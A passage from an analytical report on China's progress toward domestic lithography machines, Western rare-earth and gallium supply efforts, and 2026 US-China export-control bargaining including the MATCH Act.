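The arithmetic is correct and gives 2032 to 2038 for immersion machines (midpoint 2035) and 2037 to 2044 for EUV machines (midpoint about 2040). The forecasters call these base rates, to be adjusted for whatever is different about China.

The immersion dates are quite sensitive to which stage of ASML's history China is matched to. If Yuliangsheng's machine equals the NXT:1950i, which ASML shipped in 2009, the product method gives 2031 to 2034. If China is instead where ASML was in 2004, as UBS judged in September 2026, counting forward from 2026 at ASML's pace gives 2037 to 2040. The two estimates are six years apart, and no outsider has measured the machine to show which match is right.

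A deeper problem with ending the count in 2018 is that the 11 years from 2007 reflect the pace of the whole industry as well as the difficulty of the machine. TSMC started making 7 nm chips in 2018 because its customers and its other tools were ready for them, and nobody in 2007 was waiting for an immersion machine that could do the job. SMIC already has a 7 nm process and is waiting for a Chinese machine that can run it, which is a reason to expect Chinese immersion machines towards the early end of the range. The objection is much weaker for EUV, because chipmakers wanted ASML's EUV machines years before they worked.

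### The forecast after July

Aishengna's machines are going to factories for testing. They have not reached the forecast's milestone of large-scale commercial use, so they do not refute it. A Tom's Hardware headline wrongly gave 2038 as the date by which China would complete its first viable 7 nm-capable machine. In the forecast, 2038 is the latest date for large-scale commercial use, which comes years after a first machine.

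The July news is still some evidence of progress. The AI Futures Project had written that the best sign of progress would be Chinese chipmakers installing Chinese-made machines in their factories, which they had long refused to do. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine". Three leading chipmakers are now due to receive one. Production also began in 2026, a year before the earliest date in previous reports. Both facts support a date in the early 2030s for immersion but are almost no evidence about EUV.

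Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Liu that it was very difficult to build immersion machines that run around the clock for a year. Whether Chinese machines can do this is the test to watch, and passing it takes at least a year.

### Which milestone?

Most of the published forecasts look further apart than they are, because they date different things.

TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in volume within two to five years but thinks the country is unlikely to develop EUV machines in the next decade. Lianhe Zaobao's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术* explains that the bank judged China's maturity mainly from patents on light sources and lasers, which put China where ASML was about 15 years before volume EUV production. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, in the middle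 of the June forecast's EUV range. But patents are evidence of what engineers are trying to do, and a company can file hundreds without building a reliable laser. UBS also doubts that anyone outside China will use the Chinese machines.

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully home-made DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006 until 2019, so Patel's date and a commercial date around 2040 can both be right. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, but gave no date for any machine. The Korean scientist Ahn Jin-ho doubted that China would have an EUV machine for volume production within ten years, according to The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026).

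China's own targets are the most ambitious. A 2015 roadmap described by CSIS called for Chinese immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. A recent article by Chinese academics and executives, quoted by the AI Futures Project, suggested more modest goals for the five-year plan ending in 2030: stable production at 14 nm and a trial run of an entirely Chinese 7 nm line.

| Milestone | Immersion | EUV |
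|---|---|---|
| A machine under test | Reached in 2025, at SMIC | Light in 2025; working chips in 2028 (official aim) or 2030 (Reuters' sources) |
| Machines in production, or pre-commercial | Before 2025 (2015 roadmap); 2028–2031 (UBS); by 2030 and fully Chinese (Patel) | Before 2030 (2015 roadmap); by 2030 (Patel) |
| Large-scale commercial chipmaking | 2032–2038 at 7 nm (AI Futures Project) | 2037–2044 at 5 nm (AI Futures Project); after 2036 (UBS and Ahn) |

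The entries within each row of the table mostly don't contradict each other. China met the 2015 immersion target about a year and a half late if a handful of machines counts as production, but is still years from meeting it if the target meant machines that chipmakers would choose to buy. Even the UBS and June forecasts for immersion could both be right, because Chinese factories could use machines built in volume around 2030 to make 28 nm chips well before they trusted them to make 7 nm chips.

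### What could move the dates

China can skip some of the steps ASML took. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV plasma before it settled on tin, and Chinese engineers can start with tin. They can also hire people who worked on ASML's machines. In a 2021 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, seven industry experts rated know-how as China's most important shortage in chipmaking equipment. SMIC's rise owed much to Liang Mong Song, who came from TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him. Hackers have also broken into ASML more than once. All this shortens the time China needs to build a working machine, but it helps much less with the years of factory use in which engineers have to find the faults of their own machine.

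Money is plentiful, as the third phase of the state's main chip fund has about $48 billion to invest and lithography is an explicit target. Chinese suppliers can spend on a part because the state wants it, whereas ASML's suppliers had to see a likely profit before they spent on EUV. But two decades of state support for SMEE produced little. By 2025 Chinese companies supplied over 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese factories bought, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, according to Tom's Hardware.

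Forcing factories to use Chinese tools might achieve more. Chipmakers adding capacity in China must now buy at least half of the equipment for it from Chinese suppliers, but they can probably fill much of that quota with Chinese etchers and cleaning machines, which are good, and keep buying lithography machines from ASML. A foreign export ban would remove that option. Lin told the Financial Times that tighter restrictions could speed up Chinese toolmakers for this reason. CNAS takes the opposite view, that cutting off foreign tools would slow China down. Lin and CNAS may be describing different years, since a ban would immediately reduce China's output and take up engineers' time, but would later give its toolmakers more practice.

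Weak suppliers are the main reason to expect delay, since a single lagging part can hold up the whole machine. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf led the world in their fields before ASML needed them for EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university laboratories. SMIC is also a less experienced partner than TSMC was. When yields are already low, its engineers will find it harder to tell whether the new machine or some other step ruined a wafer.

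The largest unknown is AI. An EUV machine depends on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help write, and better simulation could replace some experiments, but people still have to polish the mirrors and expose the wafers. ASML can use the same tools, so AI may help China build a machine sooner without closing the gap. The base rates don't account for AI, which is a fair reason to forecast somewhat earlier dates than they suggest.

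### How many machines would matter for AI?

Lianhe Zaobao reported that Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, estimate that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors a year. Shilov doubts some of the think tank's estimates, but this one looks cautious. A machine that prints 275 wafers an hour for 90% of the year makes about 2.2 million exposures, enough for 64,000 wafers at 34 exposures each. At an 18% yield, each wafer has about seven working 910Cs, for a total of roughly 450,000. Real machines run slower and also print other layers, which would lower that total.

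Epoch AI's figures for the Horinger data centre imply that a 910C does about three-quarters of the work of Nvidia's H100. No speed is public for the Chinese machine. Suppose it prints half as many wafers an hour and works 70% of the time instead of 90%:

ASML machine: 100,000 × 0.75 = 75,000 H100-equivalents a year

Chinese machine: 75,000 × 0.5 × 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 29,000 H100-equivalents a year

| Computing power added each year | ASML machines needed | Chinese machines needed |
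|---|---|---|
| Huawei's estimated 2026 output (880,000 H100-equivalents) | 12 | 30 |
| A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output (2.3 million) | 31 | 79 |
| All of Nvidia's 2026 output (23 million) | 307 | About 790 |

The 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 would together support about 730,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 3% of Nvidia's 2026 output. On the more generous estimate of 450,000 processors per ASML machine, China would need fewer than 20 of its own machines, rather than 79, to add a tenth of Nvidia's output. Chinese machines would therefore start to matter for AI at somewhere between 20 and 80 a year, provided that the rest of the supply chain kept up.

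By early 2026, Chinese factories had imported 298 ASML machines of the NXT:1980i class or better. Even on a cautious estimate, these could support 22 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly Nvidia's whole output, if they made only AI processors. Huawei's output is far lower because memory is scarce, yields are low and the machines are also needed for other chips. A few dozen more lithography machines would not remove those limits.

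China's own machines would matter much more if its ASML machines began to fail. If a servicing ban put a tenth of the 298 out of action each year, China would need about 77 of its own a year to replace those 30, nearly four times what Aishengna plans to build in 2027. Replacing the 90 or so machines that China imported in each of the last two years would take about 230 Chinese ones.

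## 2025 and 2026: mineral supply outside China

Western governments were paying for mines, refineries and magnet plants while Chinese firms were learning to build immersion machines. By late 2026, plants outside China were making a good deal of neodymium and praseodymium, a few dozen tonnes a year of dysprosium and terbium, and very few magnets. New gallium and germanium projects were further behind.

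### Mines and light rare earths

Lynas and MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California, account for most of the progress. The table gives their output for July to September 2026, except that Lynas's dysprosium and terbium figure is for April to June. The MP figures come from MP Materials (2026), Lynas's neodymium and praseodymium figure from International Business Times' *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%*, and its dysprosium and terbium figure from Lynas (2026).

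| Stage | Producer | Output in the quarter | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, in tonnes of oxide | MP | 12,887 t | 51,500 t |
| Separated neodymium and praseodymium | Lynas | 2,082 t | 8,300 t |
| Separated neodymium and praseodymium | MP | 1,018 t | 4,100 t |
| Separated dysprosium and terbium | Lynas | 19 t | 76 t |
| Separated dysprosium and terbium | MP | None reported | 200 t by design |
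| Magnets | MP | None sold | About 3,000 t by design |

MP's mine output fell by 3% in a year, while its output of separated neodymium and praseodymium rose by 41%. MP used to sell its concentrate to China, but it stopped in July 2025 to comply with its deal with the Pentagon and now refines more of the ore itself.

Together the two companies separate about 12,400 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide a year. The oxide is about 86% metal by weight, and a magnet is about 30% rare earth, so this is enough for

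12,400 × 0.86 / 0.30 ≈ 35,500 tonnes of magnets

That is 62% of the 57,000 tonnes of magnets that China exported in 2025, before allowing for the material factories lose in cutting. The annual rate also overstates Lynas's output. Lynas made 7,260 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium in the year to June 2026, according to its annual report, and planned to close its Malaysian plant for about a month in the last quarter of 2026. In the March quarter, Lynas ran at about 75% of capacity, according to Quartr's *Lynas Rare Earths (LYC) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

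### Heavy rare earths

Lynas made its first dysprosium in May 2025, a month after China's licensing rule, becoming the first producer of separated heavy rare earths outside China (Argus Media, 2025). It produced 9 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium in the third quarter of 2025, 8 tonnes in the first quarter of 2026 and 19 tonnes in the second.

MP Materials (2025) planned 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year to support 10,000 tonnes of magnets, or 20 kilograms per tonne. At that ratio, Lynas's 76 tonnes would support 3,800 tonnes of magnets, about 7% of China's exports, and adding MP's 200 tonnes would raise the share to 24%. Actual coverage is higher because many exported magnets contain little or no dysprosium, but the supply of heavy rare earths outside China is still much further behind than that of light ones.

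MP said in 2025 that it would start commissioning its heavy rare-earth plant in mid-2026, and it roughly kept to that schedule. According to the German investor article *MP Materials Aktie* (2026), it began refining its stored concentrate in the third quarter and aims to deliver separated terbium and dysprosium by the end of the year. MP has been storing this concentrate since late 2023. It also intends to process material from other suppliers, and may need to, because heavy rare earths come mainly from clays in China and Myanmar. Lynas agreed in October 2026 to buy Meteoric Resources, which owns a clay project in Brazil that is not yet a mine.

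Lynas is enlarging its Malaysian plant, and the expansion has gone over budget, according to Gao (2026) in *Lynas says Malaysia heavy rare earth project has gone over budget*. The company made samarium oxide there in March 2026, a month early, and planned to separate six heavy rare earths within two years, according to NS Energy's *Lynas announces first Samarium oxide output in Malaysia*. The six are all the elements on China's April 2025 list except scandium. Users of yttrium, which in November sold for more than 100 times as much outside China as inside it, may therefore have to wait until 2028.

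The Australian company Iluka is building a third refinery at Eneabba in Western Australia, with a large government loan, to separate both light and heavy rare earths. International Business Times' *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones* (2026) reported in October that the refinery was 65% complete and within its budget of A$1.7 billion to A$1.8 billion. Iluka had already spent A$1.237 billion. At that rate, the total would be about A$1.9 billion, slightly over budget, but the final cost could be lower because builders often pay for equipment early.

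### Metal and magnets

Rare earth refineries sell oxides, which must be turned into metal before they can be made into magnets. The IEA finds that the tightest bottlenecks outside China are in this step and in making the magnets. Some of this capacity now exists. MP makes neodymium-praseodymium metal in Fort Worth, Texas, and Iluka announced its first commercial-scale dysprosium and terbium metal in October. Iluka must have used another company's oxide, since its own refinery is unfinished.

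MP made its first magnets on commercial equipment at the end of 2025, according to its annual results. General Motors approved them in the third quarter of 2026, and commercial deliveries were due to begin in the fourth. MP's finance chief warned that shipments would build slowly, because GM has stocks to use up and must introduce the magnets one vehicle programme at a time (finanzen.at's *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (2026)). MP's much larger 10X plant is due to start commissioning in late 2028. It should make 7,000 tonnes a year, which would bring MP's annual total to about 10,000 tonnes, or 18% of China's magnet exports in 2025.

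According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, existing and announced projects outside China, the leading producer, could mine nearly 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths in 2035, but refine under 40,000 and turn only about 18,000 into metals, alloys and magnets. At 30% rare earth by weight, 18,000 tonnes would make at most 60,000 tonnes of magnets, slightly more than China exported in 2025. The IEA expects demand outside China to grow by half by 2035. Magnet-making therefore limits supply for most products, while heavy rare-earth separation limits the supply of magnets that must work at high temperatures.

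### Why new refineries want a price floor

A refinery outside China can be profitable at today's price and still be a bad investment, because Chinese refiners can lower the price after it opens. The IEA estimates that operating costs outside the dominant supplier are about 50% higher on average, and that refineries there cost 20% to over 150% more to build.

Suppose a Chinese refiner spends $40 a kilogram on running costs and a Western rival $60. The rival's plant cost $1 billion, makes 4,000 tonnes a year and has to return 10% a year to its investors. That adds

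$100 million / 4 million kg = $25 per kg

The rival needs $85 a kilogram, so a market price of $100 would be enough. If the Chinese refiner cuts the price to $50, it still covers its running costs, while the rival loses $10 on every kilogram before paying its investors anything. Investors who think the two prices equally likely expect $75 on average, so the possibility of a price cut stops them from building.

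Cutting prices would be expensive for China. Its refiners make about 85% of the world's refined rare earths, so a lower price would cost them about $5.70 (0.85 / 0.15) for every dollar it cost rivals. Some of that money would stay in the country, since Chinese magnet makers would pay less for oxide. China would recover the rest only if rivals closed and the price rose again. If a government guaranteed the rivals' price, they would stay open, and China would lose its main reason for the cut.

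In July 2025 the Pentagon gave MP such a guarantee, along with an equity investment, financing and a commitment to buy the output of 10X for ten years. For ten years from October 2025, MP receives at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium:

payment per kg = $110 − market price, whenever the market price is lower

The table is based on MP's 2026 results, including those for the first and second quarters, and on the assumption that each quarter's payment covers the tonnes sold in that quarter.

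| Quarter of 2026 | Pentagon payment | Tonnes sold | Payment per kg | Implied market price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $42.3 million | 1,006 | $42 | $68 |
| April–June | $17.6 million | 1,006 | $17 | $93 |
| July–September | $8.1 million | 1,020 | $8 | $102 |

The guarantee became cheap for the Pentagon as prices rose, but if the price fell to $50, it would cost about $245 million a year at MP's present output.

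The Rhodium Group warns that price floors can hurt the factories that use the minerals, and that countries would then import more magnets or motors instead of oxide. Rare earths make up about 40% of a magnet's cost, so a magnet maker that paid $110 for the same amount of rare earths its Chinese competitor bought for $68 would have costs about 25% higher. This is a strong objection to the floor that Washington proposed to 54 countries in February 2026, which would use tariffs to keep import prices up. It hardly applies to the MP deal, because MP's customers pay the market price and the Pentagon pays the difference between that price and the floor. The objection is also weaker for carmakers than for magnet makers, because carmakers' rare-earth costs are tiny.

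Investors in dysprosium and gallium risk a bigger fall in price. MOFCOM can lower the foreign price by approving more export licences, without China cutting its domestic price. At August's prices, 200 tonnes of dysprosium oxide were worth about $290 million in Rotterdam and $60 million in China. A refinery financed on the Rotterdam price could go bankrupt at the Chinese one, and MP's price floor covers only neodymium and praseodymium.

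A price floor can also keep poor projects going. MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, said in late 2025 that most of the projects companies were promoting would not work "at virtually any price" (Scheyder, in *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers*). He benefits from having fewer subsidised competitors, but the IEA's cost figures support his claim about the smaller projects.

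### Purchase contracts, public money and stockpiles

Long purchase contracts can have some of the same effects. Floor-price contracts now cover more than half of Lynas's output. Quartr reports that Lynas signed an updated 12-year supply agreement with JARE, the Japanese venture that invested in it after 2010, and a binding letter of intent with the American government. MP has a long-term contract to supply gadolinium to an American aerospace and defence company.

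The European Union has relied more on targets. Under its Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, the bloc aims by 2030 to process 40% of the strategic raw materials it uses and to buy no more than 65% of any of them from a single outside country. The law does not penalise governments that miss these targets, and it does not guarantee producers a price. The IEA lists refining projects in France, Estonia and the United Kingdom, but Malaysia and the United States account for most of the planned capacity.

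Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public finance to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023. The IEA estimates that meeting demand for magnet rare earths outside China would cost $60 billion in public and private money over ten years. It also warns that governments have paid out much less than they promised. Total investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025.

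Stockpiles can protect buyers sooner than new refineries can. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of their exposed imports of magnet rare earths for a net operating cost of about $200 million. A year's worth is about eight times the magnet trade that buyers lost in spring 2025. According to Johnston, the US government had no stockpile of heavy rare earths as of February 2026. That month it announced Project Vault, a minerals reserve for manufacturers, with a $10 billion loan from its Export-Import Bank. It would have been better to build a reserve before the export controls, because anyone buying dysprosium for storage now competes with the few magnet makers outside China.

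### Gallium and germanium

Gallium supply should be easier to replace because the quantities are small. China's net exports in 2022 were about 159 tonnes. In October 2025 the American and Australian governments announced support for a plant that would recover 100 tonnes a year at an Alcoa alumina refinery in Western Australia. The Greek company Metlen plans to produce another 50 tonnes a year at its own refinery by 2028. Together, the two refineries could replace nearly all of China's 2022 net exports.

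Alcoa aimed to start producing gallium in 2026. If it has, the output had no visible effect on prices by November, when gallium still cost 12 times as much outside China as inside it. The business case depends on high prices, since 100 tonnes a year would bring in $230 million at May's price of $2,300 a kilogram but less than $28 million at the mid-2023 price of $275. Producing the raw metal is also only the first step, and the IEA reports that makers of ultra-high-purity gallium depend on one or two suppliers of specialised equipment.

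Germanium supply depends on zinc smelters, which are doing poorly. Mining companies normally pay smelters a fee to treat their ore, but a shortage of ore and the expansion of Chinese smelting have pushed the fees for zinc below zero. The IEA expects many smelters outside China to come under pressure if this continues. If a smelter closes, its germanium production ends too. In late 2024, Congo began sending germanium concentrate from reprocessed mine waste to the Belgian refiner Umicore, one of the few promised projects to have started. Korea Zinc plans a larger project in Clarksville, Tennessee, which would replace an old zinc smelter and also recover gallium and germanium, but it is not due to start until 2029.

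### China's controls on refining technology

China also restricts exports of technology that its rivals need. Its catalogue of banned technology exports, revised in December 2023, covers methods for extracting and separating rare earths and for making rare-earth metals, alloys and some magnets. China proposed controls on gallium-extraction technology in January 2025 and adopted them that July. The broader technology rules of October 2025 remain suspended.

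These bans delay new refineries more than they prevent them. Lynas and MP separate rare earths without Chinese help, but each took years to learn how. A newcomer has to find engineers who can balance hundreds of separation tanks, and buy equipment from a handful of suppliers. The IEA says that separation cells, the casting machines that make alloy flakes, and metal-making furnaces can take several years to arrive. The Rhodium Group reports that China has restricted exports of several kinds of processing equipment, and in February 2026 barred exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese firms, including the magnet maker TDK. Japan makes most of the sintered magnets produced outside China, so this measure hit the main existing alternative to Chinese supply.

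Beijing can also offer the technology as a reward. In October 2025 it was in talks with Malaysia about a project there. Malaysia has large deposits but cannot process them (Asia Financial's *Trump Taps Southeast Asia For Rare Earths Amid China Uncertainty*).

### Using less

Cutting the dysprosium in each magnet could help sooner than a new mine. Manufacturers already save some by coating the grain boundaries and by making the grains smaller, because small grains resist demagnetization better. In 2016 Honda and the steelmaker Daido announced a hybrid-car motor whose magnets contained no heavy rare earths. Such magnets suit motors that can be kept cool, and a carmaker has to redesign and retest the motor to use them. The IEA credits Japan's policies after 2010 with cutting the country's total rare-earth use by 30%, while an account quoted by Parsons and colleagues puts the cut at half.

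Recycling will take longer. Most recycled material today is scrap from magnet factories, which are mainly in China. The IEA thinks recycling could reduce the need for newly mined magnet rare earths by up to 35%, but only by 2050, once large numbers of electric cars and wind turbines reach the end of their lives. Europe should have half of the world's magnet scrap from wind turbines by 2030, which would give it an early advantage. Apple has agreed to buy magnets that MP will make from recycled material, with deliveries due from 2027.

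### How soon?

On 17 November 2026, at a meeting in Manila with the leaders of Australia, India and Japan, President Trump said of China's rare-earth production that "we're going to catch them within 10 months, they say" (Gulf News' *Quad’s big critical minerals push* (2026)). He added that the United States would have everything it needed by then. Berliner Zeitung's *Seltene Erden* noted that he did not explain the calculation. The table compares his claim with other forecasts.

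| Forecast | Date | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | September 2027 | The United States catches China and meets its own needs |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | 2030 | China's share of neodymium and praseodymium falls by 21 percentage points |
| Reuters, from IEA data | 2030 | China supplies about 60% of magnet rare earths; the United States meets about 95% of its own demand |
| Reuters, from IEA data | 2030 | The West still depends on China for 91% of its heavy rare earths |
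| IEA | 2035 | The leading refiner's share falls to 70%, from 85% in 2025 |

The Reuters figures come from Jackson and Parodi's *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much*. Bloomberg's forecast that shortages will persist comes from *New rare earth supply falls short of rising global demand*. Reuters' 60% and the IEA's 70% can both describe refining only if China regains share after 2030. Reuters may have counted a different stage, and its projection assumes that every project finishes on time. The IEA attaches a similar condition to its figure.

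The first of Trump's two claims is out of reach. China mined 270,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025 and the United States about 51,000, and MP's mine has barely exceeded that rate since. The second claim is already partly true. MP's neodymium and praseodymium would be enough for about 11,700 tonnes of magnets a year, twice what the United States was importing directly from China in early 2026, though the country also buys many magnets inside finished goods. But MP's only working magnet plant could make a quarter of those 11,700 tonnes at full capacity, and management expects it to contribute only modestly in 2027. The 10X plant will open more than a year after Trump's deadline.

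Jack Lifton of the Critical Minerals Institute, a Canadian think tank, argued that money alone could not, in a few years, reproduce a system that took China decades to build (McLaughlin (2026), in *Trump Says US Rare Earths Production Will Match China’s Within 10 Months*). MP's experience supports him. The company made magnets on commercial equipment in December 2025 but needed most of another year to qualify them with its first big customer. Dysprosium and terbium will probably take longest. If MP's new plant reached its full 200 tonnes in 2027, the United States could supply its own magnet makers, while Japan and Europe would still compete for Lynas's output and whatever China chose to license.

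## 2026: the truce and whether the threats deter

American carmakers will still need Chinese magnets when the Busan truce runs out in January 2027, and Chinese chipmakers will still need ASML's engineers. Each government could therefore have seriously harmed the other in 2026. Neither brought back the controls it had suspended, but both applied pressure in smaller ways. By early December the US Congress was also close to passing a ban on immersion machines, though the White House said it had not wanted the ban.

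### The year's moves

China imposed its harshest controls of the year on Japan, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi commented on Taiwan. It tightened its export rules in January, and over the next two months its shipments of controlled products to Japan fell by 43% and its rare earth shipments there by 78%, according to CSIS. On 24 February it barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese firms. The Rhodium Group points out that China also limited what foreign companies could sell those firms. It had suspended this kind of third-country rule under the truce.

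In April Beijing introduced regulations that let officials fine foreign firms, freeze their assets and restrict their trade if they help enforce foreign laws that China thinks other countries wrongly apply beyond their borders, Zhang reported for The Epoch Times. By late November the US government had counted six Chinese decrees since April governing how companies with operations in China behave at home and abroad, according to Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning, citing double standards*. American officials warned that companies could lose their Chinese assets by obeying American export controls, and that those looking for other suppliers also faced risks, Sky News Arabia reported. ASML had already told investors it might face "conflicting regulations and legal liabilities".

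On 5 August China retaliated for measures by the US Federal Communications Commission and Department of Homeland Security. It tightened licensing for drones and drone parts bound for the United States, opened a national-security investigation into imported printers and copiers, and took measures against seven American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). None of these measures covered rare earths or gallium. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called its response "generally restrained" and promised more if Washington added restrictions.

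Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had secured only a two-month extension of the truce, and that American officials complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls until 10 January 2027. BIS did the same for the Affiliates Rule.

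A week later, on 16 November, BIS issued a rule on remote access, by which Chinese companies use advanced AI chips in data centres abroad. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) carries a notice of the rule. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen within days. MOFCOM said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, according to The Straits Times. On 24 November the ministry still extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers until 27 January.

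The next day Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, VOA (2026) reported. *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the rate was in line with what China had already agreed to, but that American officials said they could double it if trade talks collapsed. On 30 November China announced that certain advanced robots would need export licences from 29 December. Within hours, the United States issued its warning about Chinese decrees. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the first suspensions end.

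### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses of Congress in April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would bar sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also require licences, which officials would normally refuse, for equipment sales to any factory or affiliate of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong or Huawei. The original text treated servicing and spare parts the same way. If the bill passed, Trump could not relax these limits in a trade deal without another act of Congress.

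The bill gives allies time to adopt equivalent rules. The Senate's version allows 150 days and a possible 90 more, and the House's allows 240, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* in Amuse on X, a newsletter opposed to the bill. If the Netherlands or Japan refused, the Commerce Department would extend the foreign direct product rule to foreign machines containing American technology, which Casteels says means nearly everything ASML builds. If Trump signed the bill on 20 December, the deadline would fall between mid-May and mid-August 2027. Chinese buyers could import 37 to 60 more machines by then at their recent pace of about 90 a year.

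Dutch ministers went to Washington twice in quick succession to discuss the bill, the second time in June (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that month that his government shared the concern about advanced chip technology but wanted to judge each export application separately. By November the Dutch were calling the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the government was working to stop the bill from passing.

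European officials had assumed for months that Trump's taste for deals would stop the bill. When they complained to the White House, it replied that the bill was Congress's idea, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. A lead sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, refused to soften the bill for European industry. Prime Minister Rob Jetten would not say whether the Netherlands might use ASML's position as leverage, but he ruled nothing out (Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*). Because American chipmakers need ASML's machines as much as anyone, his answer at least hinted at a threat against an ally.

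On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the MATCH Act in the final version of the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The negotiated text no longer bans ASML from servicing restricted machines but requires it to ask for American permission. The Dutch rejected this compromise on 4 December and said they would consider how to resist the law if it passed, according to tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. Neither house had voted on the final text as of 5 December, but the act will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

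### Which measures did the threats stop?

Officials rarely admit that a threat stopped them, and nobody can count the measures they never proposed. The table compares the main cases of deterrence and compellence.

| Measure | Threat it faced | What happened | Evidence that the threat mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch refusal of EUV machines, since 2019 | No Chinese threat on record in 2019; mineral controls later | Still in force, never offered in a trade deal | None |
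| American chip rules of October 2023 and December 2024 | China's gallium and germanium licences | Issued anyway | None |
| American block on the H20 processor, April 2025 | Magnet shortage | Reversed in July 2025 | Some, but Nvidia also lobbied |
| American Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | China's October rare-earth controls | Suspended to January 2027 | Strong: a direct exchange |
| Further American export controls after Busan | Return of the October controls | Almost none for a year | Fairly good, but indirect |
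| American remote-access rule, November 2026 | Warnings since August of more countermeasures | Issued days before a summit | None |
| MATCH Act, 2026 | MOFCOM's warning in April | Softened on servicing, otherwise advancing | None; allies and toolmakers objected too |
| China's October 2025 controls | American tariff of 100% and software controls | Suspended to January 2027 | Strong: a direct exchange |
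| China's curbs on Japan, 2026 | No public threat from Tokyo | Imposed twice | None |

The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of Chinese pressure working. Even Camba, who expects China's leverage to fade, credits the rare-earth threat with the United States pausing the rule. But the rule was already in force, so this was compellence, which means pressuring a state to reverse something it has done, rather than deterrence.

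The best evidence of deterrence comes from the months after Busan. CSIS found that Washington had effectively paused every export-control action that might seem to affect China. MOFCOM's complaints of 1 December, reported in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026), are a useful check because the ministry had every reason to list all the US measures it could find. It cited more than 20 FCC measures, sanctions on AI start-ups and planned investment rules, but the main new export control it named was November's rule on remote access. Washington seems to have avoided the kind of measure that provoked China in October 2025 while continuing to act against China through other agencies.

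The remote-access rule ended that caution. The Commerce Department issued it, but Eastland reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it. Treasury Secretary Bessent had announced the truce extension two months earlier, so his officials presumably judged that China would not abandon the truce over the rule. They were right in the short run, as China extended the minerals suspension eight days later and its next export controls covered robots. China may still be saving a stronger response for January.

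There is little evidence that the threat of withholding Western chipmaking machines has restrained China. China's retreat in October 2025 followed threats of tariffs and software controls. China also restricted exports to Japan, even though Chinese lithography machines depend on Japanese coaters and resist. But Japan never publicly threatened to withhold the coaters or resist, so the case is weak evidence of how China would respond to an explicit threat.

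The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* describes "mutually assured disruption", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In 1965 the strategist Glenn Snyder suggested that if two nuclear powers both fear an all-out war, each may feel safer starting a small one. This helps explain the smaller disputes of 2026 over drones, printers, telecoms rules and robots. Both governments could pursue them because neither expected the other to respond by cutting off magnets or servicing for chip-making machines.

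### Other explanations

President Trump's own preferences could explain much of the American restraint, even if China had made no threats. Frankel, in *Speak Loudly, Carry a Small Stick*, argues that Trump treats China as a commercial counterparty and that his bursts of pressure rarely last more than a few weeks. In 2018 Trump worked to lift a ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, five years before China began requiring licences for gallium exports. In late 2025 his administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to some Chinese customers, although Beijing, according to Camba, signalled that it meant to limit purchases. Since China was reluctant to accept this concession, fear of losing minerals is a poor explanation for it.

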